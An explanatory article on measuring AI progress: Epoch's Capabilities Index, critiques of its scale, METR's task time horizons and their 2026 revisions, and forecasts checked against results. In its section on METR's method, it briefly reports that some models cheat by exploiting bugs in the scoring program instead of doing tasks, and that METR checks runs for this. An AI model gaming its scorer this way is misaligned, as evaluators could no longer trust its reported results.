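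*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also looked for signs that companies train their models for particular tests. It estimated each model's capability twice, once from recent benchmarks that leading companies had publicly reported and once from recent benchmarks that they had not. The reported benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher on average, about a seventh of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. This difference could easily be due to chance. The result rules out a very large overall distortion, but a company could still have tuned one model for one test.

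The formula mispredicted some scores. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than predicted and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher. On GeoBench, which asks models to work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google more on images. It is stronger evidence that the index misses differences in what models are good at, because a single number can't rank Claude above Gemini on one task and below it on another.

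Two models with the same ECI can therefore differ a lot on a particular test. In Epoch's earlier data, Falcon-40B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B both had an ECI of about 104, but Falcon scored 25% on GSM8K and Qwen scored 66%.

Nobody sets weights for the ECI, but the choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, which would give the same questions about twice as much influence on the result. The current list includes two versions of ARC-AGI and two of OSWorld, a test of computer use, so those skills probably count for more than they would with one entry each. By contrast, Artificial Analysis publishes its weights, so readers can dispute them.

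### Separate scales for separate skills

One response to these misfits is to publish more than one number. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software, Epoch keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and recalculates each model's capability from its scores in that field only. A model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160, even if its own general score is 155. For cybersecurity, Epoch first has to add 34 cybersecurity tests, because the general index contains almost none.

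These versions show which models are unusually strong in a field, but not which field is advancing fastest, because the calculation scales every version to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If AI were improving twice as fast at mathematics as at everything else, the mathematics version's long-run trend would not show it.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab wanted to measure people and models together, so *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four scales instead of one. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, and many models do the opposite. A single scale can't represent this because it has to make one of the tests harder for everybody. The paper gives each model and each group of people a score on all four scales, and lets each benchmark depend on them to different degrees. The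 lab named the scales after the tests that dominate them: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks with tools), and older question-answering tests.

Four scales predicted held-out scores much better than one. But the data filled only 6% of the table, and the calculation did not reach a stable answer without extra assumptions. The lab had to assume, for instance, that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at every skill, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. There is good evidence that AI ability has more than one dimension, but not yet enough test results to measure several dimensions reliably.

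### Are equal steps on the scale really equal?

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Epoch adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the score, but it treats changes in the trend's slope as signs of faster or slower progress.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the scores don't support this. Lewis accepts that the order of the models is broadly meaningful, since a model that does better on many tests is probably more capable, but disputes that the size of the gaps between them is meaningful too. If one pupil gets six out of ten in a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it doesn't follow that the first is 50% better.

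Lewis's first point is that the gaps between scores depend on the choice of curve. The logistic function treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%, at one unit each. Epoch assumes this equivalence rather than deriving it from the data. If a straight line with the same slope at 50% replaces the S-shaped curve, the three models from the earlier example score 0.92 (A), 1.52 (B) and 2.44 (C). They stay in the same order, but B is no longer halfway between the other two. With A fixed at 130 and C at 150, B falls from 140 to about 138.

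Real data don't show which curve is right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that a straight line with limits at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve (R² of 0.868 and 0.864, respectively).

Lewis concedes that this problem is fairly minor. Changing the curve could alter the gap between two neighbouring models, but it would barely alter the broad picture. To show this, Lewis replaced every model's ECI with its rank, which discards all information about gaps. The ranks and the original scores correlated at about 0.97, and the charts looked much alike. So the objection matters when somebody uses the index to decide which of two recent upgrades was larger, but not when they compare models several years apart.

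The similarity to ranks is only partly reassuring, because a chart of ranks depends on how often companies release models. If a company split one large improvement into 100 small releases, the chart would rise by 100 steps instead of one. The ECI doesn't have this flaw directly, but Lewis thinks it has a related one, because its scale depends on which tests people happen to write.

Lewis's more serious objection is that the ECI may have come to measure reasoning more than general ability. Test makers want to distinguish between current models, so they write questions about the skills on which those models are improving. From 2024 on, many new benchmarks concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies were releasing models trained to reason. Lewis calculated that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones.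 Part of the faster progress that Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds from 2024 could come from this change in the tests.

The formula can distinguish improvements in models from changes in tests only because it assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, though it may be shifted or stretched. That is unlikely to be exactly true. On a test whose last few questions are extremely hard, going from 73% to 88% might take far more than one unit of ability. Without the assumption, the data are enough to rank models but not to measure the gaps between them.

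Lewis calls the evidence about slopes far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if newer tests did separate models more sharply and the formula allowed for this correctly. Older tests might also have shallow slopes because most of the models tested on them scored near the top or the bottom. Epoch could investigate by running a varied set of old and new tests on models from before and after 2024, although many of the old tests are too easy for recent models.

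A third objection is that a point on the scale represents different amounts of improvement on different tests. Ten ECI points multiply a model's odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI, because the benchmarks have different slopes. Even if the slopes were all the same, the scale would measure success on test questions, which may not rise in step with the ability the tests are meant to measure.

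Psychologists have met the same problems when testing people, even with better data. An ability test may have hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers, while Lewis counts roughly 50 benchmarks and 200 models in the ECI. When researchers link the tests that children take in successive school years, the gap between strong and weak pupils can widen or narrow with age depending on the statistical method. IQ scales don't solve the problem, because test designers fit the scores to a bell curve, which makes the step from 85 to 100 equal to the step from 130 to 145 by definition.

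The replies to Lewis dispute the importance of the argument more than its logic. One reader wrote that practically everyone who works on these measures already agrees with it. Another pointed out that temperature scales also rest on conventions, and that scientists and engineers judge a measure by whether it predicts outcomes they care about. Predictive success is a fair defence of the ECI as a summary of test results, since the index predicts many scores that models have not yet obtained. It doesn't support the claim that equal steps are equally impressive, because predicting scores requires only that the scale and the curve work together.

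People's impressions offer little help in checking a common scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the later step less impressive. The paper suggests that people had grown used to the models released in between, or that the estimate for GPT-3 was unreliable because few scores were available. Lewis's explanation is that the step sizes were only a product of the method. Nobody has an independent measure of capability that could show which explanation is right.

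Lewis accepts that some scales are better than others. People can often judge that one gap is larger than another when the difference is obvious, and by that standard the ECI is much closer to an even scale than, say, the ECI raised to the 250th power. Readers can reasonably conclude from the index that AI improved a great deal between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but a claim that progress was 20% faster in one year than in the year before needs other evidence.

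*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends giving up the single number and instead tracking important milestones or comparing the work of older and newer models side by side. This avoids false precision and suits questions such as whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. But someone still has to choose the milestones, and a list of them can't show how close a model is to the next one.

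## Can progress be measured by the length of tasks AI can do?

METR's time horizon is measured in familiar units of time, whereas an ECI score of 150 means nothing by itself. A time horizon of two hours refers to work that takes a skilled person two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure as a way to express what AI can do in human terms, and METR's chart of it has become the most famous in the field. METR is a non-profit organisation with about 30 staff in Berkeley, California. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, it is funded mainly by private philanthropies, and the large AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash.

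### How METR turns test results into hours

METR starts with tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed. For most of 2026 it used a set of 228. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, and 157 are problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take about a minute to 30 hours. The other five are AI research problems that take at least eight hours.

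METR then hires skilled professionals and times them doing each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. They have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or four hours, while the ordinary average is five. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that ordinary averages would make the tasks about 25% longer. If nobody succeeded, or nobody tried, a researcher estimates the length.

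Next, METR gives the model a scaffold, adjusts it on a small separate set of tasks and starts six independent runs on every task in the main set. Some models cheat, for example by exploiting a bug in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR uses both software and manual checks to look for cheating in the runs. Several people review anything suspicious and correct the score if necessary. A full test takes at least one to two weeks.

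Finally, a computer fits a curve to the model's passes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch uses for the ECI, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For each model, METR finds the *h* and *β* that make the observed results most likely. METR also gives similar tasks less weight, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

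The curve gives a horizon for any success rate *p*:

horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and a slope of ln 2 per doubling of task length, so *β* is 1. Its odds of success then halve each time the task length doubles.

| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 2 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
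| 8 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |

The 80% horizon is two hours, a quarter of the 50% horizon. Real curves can be much shallower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but figures that Alexander Barry calculated for METR in March 2026 imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

### Human hours, not machine hours

An AI's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, expressed as the time a person would need. People often mistake it for how long the AI can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in much less than eight hours.

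The horizon also does not measure the volume of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR has in mind work such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's original task set. Of the tasks roughly that long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who repeats a failed request may therefore be wasting time.

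The people METR times for comparison have the relevant skills but are new to the project. Someone who has worked on the same software for years might finish a "two-hour" task in much less time.

### The record up to May 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee lists some points on the chart: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. The chart has a logarithmic scale, so steady doubling appears as a straight line.

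In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also recalculated the horizons of 14 models. Most stayed close to their old values, but some moved a lot.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
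| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The estimates for older models mostly fell and those for newer models mostly rose, which made the trend line steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it concedes that it had no strict rule for choosing them. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but to calculate it METR had to reuse its old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

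Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February 2026, with an interval of roughly five to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find the upper limit of its ability, and it had none longer than 30 hours.

Because there was so little data on long tasks, the result depended heavily on data from short ones. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its success rate had risen. This happened because occasional failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. When Barry removed the tasks whose solutions are public, the horizon fell from 12 hours to seven hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few AI research problems.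 Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, but even if that is right, those few problems accounted for almost five hours of the estimate.

METR also made an error in its own calculation, which until 3 March 2026 included a penalty that made all the curves too shallow. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The task set was close to saturation. The chart was also an incomplete record of the frontier, because METR had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

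There was other evidence that the best models could handle longer work. In April, METR's *Research* listed early results from MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks that would take people weeks. AI agents completed some of them, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. But rebuilding an existing program is an unusually well-defined job, so success at it is weak evidence that AI can do other work of the same length.

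### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version of the measure on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the abilities AI companies need for their own research and development. Its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier set, as well as more open-ended ones.

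The longer tasks let METR measure the best models again. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main results: models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the original paper's seven-month doubling time.

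Much of the difference between the figures comes from the periods they cover, so they do not show that progress has doubled in speed since 2025. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. The new rate of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls within that interval. Faisal and Newsroom America both describe the original chart as showing a doubling every four months, which is close to version 1.1's rate since 2023, but the paper reported seven months.

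A crude check gives a similar answer. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and Astra had one of about 40 hours in September. That is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. The check offers some rough support, but the two values come from different sets of tasks, and the first could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The method changed along with the tasks. Human completion times are hard to get for long tasks, which makes estimates of difficulty more important, and Kinniment and colleagues explain in an appendix how they made theirs. Another appendix contains diagnostics for the time horizon. A month earlier, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) had recommended reading horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as task sets grow to include longer tasks.

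Models did much worse on work that requires judgement. In one task, they designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tasks, and the models' scores rely on human opinion, but the results fit how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for success, works best when a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to apply to a question such as which research project to start, where the answer may take months to emerge.

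Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. The failure to design a useful evaluation is especially important because METR added these tasks to learn how far AI can automate AI research, and deciding what to measure is a large part of research.

### Who set the human times?

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's data on how long tasks take humans are too poor to support the chart. METR found its testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. For the original version of the chart, they produced 286 successful attempts at 97 longer tasks, or about three per task. Witkin objects that three people from one social network cannot represent all software engineers. METR also paid testers $50 to $100 an hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly.

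The criticism of the sample is fair, but the hourly pay is less of a problem than it sounds, because METR also offered bonuses for success and speed. If a task takes people four hours on average, a tester who earns $100 an hour loses $100 in wages by finishing an hour early, but the bonus for the fastest time is $400. Anyone with a chance of winning it has a strong incentive to be quick.

METR concedes that its task times are rough. Kwa notes that top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempt times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four.

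These errors greatly affect the level of the horizon but have much less effect on the trend. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the times would cut GPT-4's horizon from four minutes to two and Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to six. The later model's horizon would still be 180 times as long, so the doubling time would not change.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, used METR's data to test how errors affect the time horizons and their doubling time. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between testers would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

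Some of the errors make AI look worse. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, although their attempts suggest that the task takes longer than the successful times indicate. ErnestScribbler found that including them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Noise inflates horizons at the top of the scale, because the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates. Barry calculated that correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but could not rule out no change. The two corrections are similar in size and work in opposite directions, so the published figure may be roughly right, though partly by luck.

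Witkin also suspects contamination, having found public solutions for about a third of the identifiable task families. Barry's check for version 1.1 answers most of this concern. Only about 15% of that version's tasks are public, and removing them changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10% for most models. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

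METR's tasks rarely involve other people, limited resources or mistakes that cannot be undone. The surroundings seldom change unless the AI changes them. Kwa and colleagues listed these differences from real work themselves and rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness. Witkin points out that no model in the paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of those tasks, and thinks this should have been the main result. The models all date from March 2025 or earlier, so the figure does not show what current models can do. It is still good evidence that a single time horizon hides large differences between tasks.

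METR has found the same gap in several other ways. Agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests score it. Maintainers who reviewed AI-written fixes for METR would have rejected roughly half of those that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, according to METR's *Notes*. In a randomised trial in early 2025, when the best models already had horizons of about an hour, experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19% longer over tasks with AI tools than without them.

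The gap between fields is larger still. Kwa reports that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models were bad at reading the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes at physically making coffee. But when METR compared nine benchmarks, it found broadly similar rates of improvement across fields, including mathematics, robotics and self-driving. So the choice of field greatly affects the length of the horizon, but seems to have less effect on how fast it grows.

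Messiness within one field is a harder case, because if the gap between tests and real work grew, the trend would be misleading too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has some of the best data on this, with estimates of how often agents at the company complete researchers' actual tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
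| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

A model with a 40-hour horizon and a curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's should succeed on more than 80% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents succeeded on less than half. Their success also depended on the type of work. They completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

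METR's formula can turn the OpenAI figures into rough horizons if we treat each range of task lengths as a single task in the middle of that range. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months, which is somewhat slower than every 3.6 months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% estimates are shaky because both ranges are far longer than 15 minutes, so the curve has to extend well beyond the data.

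Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches a similar conclusion from more detailed figures. It puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work, after an allowance for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes for Google's. It also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. Company tasks are messier than METR's, and their human completion times also assume people who know the project. That second difference would explain part of the gap in horizon length, but not the slower growth.

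Five or seven months inside one company is too short to overturn a seven-year trend, but the evidence suggests slower progress on real work, especially where reliability matters. The latest models also fall short on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

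### Is half the time good enough?

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, some observers worried that AI had outgrown the chart. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that this was true only at a 50% success rate, which is a low bar. Marcus considers unreliability the main weakness of generative AI, and a measure that allows failure half the time does not address it. According to Naam, Mythos stood at about four hours on METR's chart for an 80% success rate.

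METR agrees that people should not delegate every task shorter than a model's 50% horizon to it. Kwa writes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly when mistakes are expensive and hard to notice. For the earlier example model with an eight-hour horizon, the formula gives a 98% horizon of about ten minutes.

The ten-minute figure is only a calculation, because METR cannot measure success rates that high. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

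METR's other defence is that the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate to the 50% one, so horizons at higher success rates probably follow the same trend. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because both horizons come from one curve with two adjustable numbers and so are not independent measurements. A model that gets better at long tasks can even receive a lower 80% horizon, because the new successes make its curve shallower. Barry found that other reasonable curves can double the 80% horizon of a recent model while reducing its 50% horizon by up to 35%.

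Marcus is therefore right about the level, and the bar greatly affects how capable the chart makes AI look. OpenAI's internal results suggest that the bar might also change the trend, but that remains an open question.

### Errors that would bend the line

An error changes the trend when it affects short and long tasks differently. Tom Cunningham, one of Kwa's colleagues at METR, has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times. In version 1.1, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. If its researchers consistently overestimate how long the long tasks take, recent models look better than they are, while GPT-4's horizon stays the same.

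An error in the newest estimate distorts a short trend more than a long one. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon rose from four minutes to 12 hours, doubling every 4.7 months. If Opus 4.6's horizon were really six hours, the doubling time would be 5.4 months. But between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from about three hours to 12, doubling every three months. With the six-hour figure, the doubling time would be six months. An error that barely changes the long-term trend can therefore create or hide a sudden acceleration, which is what people most often look for in the newest points.

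ErnestScribbler raises another possibility that only METR could check. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an ordinary tester would need. The chart would then underestimate the horizons of recent models, and progress would be faster than it shows.

Fithian questions whether equal steps along the chart are equally hard for AI, much as Lewis does for the ECI. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold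 increases.

This weakens the case that the straight line shows steady progress, but it does not make recent progress look smaller. The leading models crossed most of the easy stretch in the period from GPT-4 to o1. The growth since then, from 40 minutes to about a working week, has been in a range where longer tasks are harder, at least as far as Fithian's data go.

Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty on some kinds of work. OpenAI found that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, models did not fail more often at the expensive jobs, even though those should generally take longer. Kwa writes that he still does not know why.

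## How well do these records forecast AI progress?

Forecasters can use a tracker's record to extend a trend, spot a change of pace, or check an old forecast against what happened. Most forecasts of test scores since 2024 have turned out too low because AI has improved faster than its long-term trend. Forecasters who relied on the faster recent trend came closer. The record is much less useful for predicting when AI will take over ordinary work.

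### Extending a trend

Small errors in a growth rate become large errors in a projection. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 40 hours, roughly what METR measured for GPT-6 Astra. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then in two years it will be 40 × 2^(24/*d*) hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon in two years | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | 430 hours | 11 |
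| 5 months | 28-fold | 1,110 hours | 28 |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 2,560 hours | 64 |
| 3.6 months | 102-fold | 4,060 hours | 102 |

The last two doubling times differ by only 12 days, but one projection is 59% higher than the other. Nobody knows the doubling time that precisely. METR's January 2026 estimate for models released since 2023 had an interval of 107 to 161 days, so growth over two years could be anywhere from 23-fold to 113-fold even if the trend continues unchanged.

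Forecast errors grow more slowly for the ECI because it has risen in roughly straight lines. If a forecaster misjudges its yearly gain by one point, the forecast will be off by only two points after two years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that the best models had gained 0.55 units a year on its scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about 13 points a year on the public index, close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

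The paper extended this line for three years and projected a score of about 4.4 units by October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. To make the projected score easier to interpret, it converted it into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The conversion from score to time horizon is less reliable than the score itself. The paper's text equates 0.55 units a year with a time horizon that doubles about every five months, while a footnote gives about four. The paper's formula supports the footnote, since it multiplies the horizon by 7.6 for a gain of 0.55 units. Over three years, the horizon would grow about 150-fold with a five-month doubling time and about 500-fold with a four-month one. The 17-week figure is also hard to reproduce. The formula converts 4.4 units to about 1,900 hours, which is 48 weeks at 40 hours a week or 11 weeks around the clock.

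The projected scores themselves have been close so far. A straight line rising 13 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 puts the best model at about 161 by June 2026. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, released that month, a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159 to 166. However, this comparison covers less than a third of the three-year projection, and Epoch has changed how it calculates scores since the paper came out.

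*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024 and found that the trend slightly underestimated the next year's models. The paper deliberately chose that date as the worst time to make such a forecast. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models that month, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and every later record in the paper's data belongs to a reasoning model.

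The shortfall grew with time. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Adding 6 points a year to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 gives a forecast of about 142 two years later. The actual score was 20 points higher than that, which is as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

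### Has progress sped up?

A change of pace is hard to recognise as it happens, because a few unusually good models can look like the start of a faster trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes an attempt to detect accelerations automatically. A program fits two straight lines to the frontier, picks the date where they should meet, and reports an acceleration if the second line is steep enough compared with the first. In simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of pace within two to three months.

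The detector also raised many false alarms. When the simulated data contained no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose the pace really changes in 20 of every 100 periods and the detector catches all 20. It will also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80 periods, so three in five alarms will be wrong. The paper recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

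On real data, the program placed a break in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase fell just short of the paper's twofold threshold for a detection. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar 90% acceleration in the ECI in the same month. It also reports a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons six months later, in October 2024. The break in the ECI came five months before the first reasoning models, so those models may not fully explain the acceleration.

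In April 2026, Epoch AI tested how well different curves predict four measures of AI ability: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on the machine-learning test WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date. A more flexible curve will nearly always fit old data better, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to only the early results, measured its errors over the following six months, then added one more result and repeated the process.

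For three of the four measures, a single straight line from 2023 onwards predicted poorly. A pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so Epoch could not say exactly how fast progress now is. The pair also benefited from hindsight, because when Epoch chose which lines and curves to test, it already knew that reasoning models would matter, which no forecaster could have known in early 2024.

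WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because the test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models for such conditions. But the record held only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a modest change.

The timing of releases is one of several things that can make progress look faster than it is. If companies publish a new model every month instead of every six months, the record rises in more steps, and an analysis that counts every release equally gives that period more weight. Epoch checked for this by filling in a value for every day between releases, and its conclusions stayed the same.

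A test that has become too easy can also make progress appear to accelerate. Lee points out that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, and that this did much to create the impression of a sudden acceleration. But METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was so uncertain that the jump could have been due to measurement error.

The choice of tests is harder to rule out as an explanation for the acceleration. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up in the same way. There is good evidence that progress on easily checked tasks accelerated in 2024, but little evidence about whether it did on other tasks.

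### Forecasts against results

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that lasted less than two months. On 14 January 2026, the longest time horizon on METR's chart was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend of slightly under two doublings a year implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of December. Cotra suspected the trend had sped up and raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40.

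METR then measured a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February. Cotra did not take the exact number literally, but noted that the model had at least once solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. On 5 March, Cotra, by then working at METR, revised the forecast to more than 100 hours.

Cotra's January forecast was too low, and the March revision may prove too high. GPT-6 Astra reached a time horizon of about 40 hours in September, the top of Cotra's original range, with three months left in the year. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 70 hours by the end of the year. This comparison is rough because METR measured Astra on a new set of tasks. Still, the hard part of forecasting was choosing which past period's trend to extend. A forecaster who assumed in January that the horizon would double every four months would have predicted about 48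 hours, closer to the likely result than either of Cotra's figures.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked a wider set of forecasts in October. Some were Todd's own, made in August 2025 for the forecasting panel LEAP. Others came from AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events).

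| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
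| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

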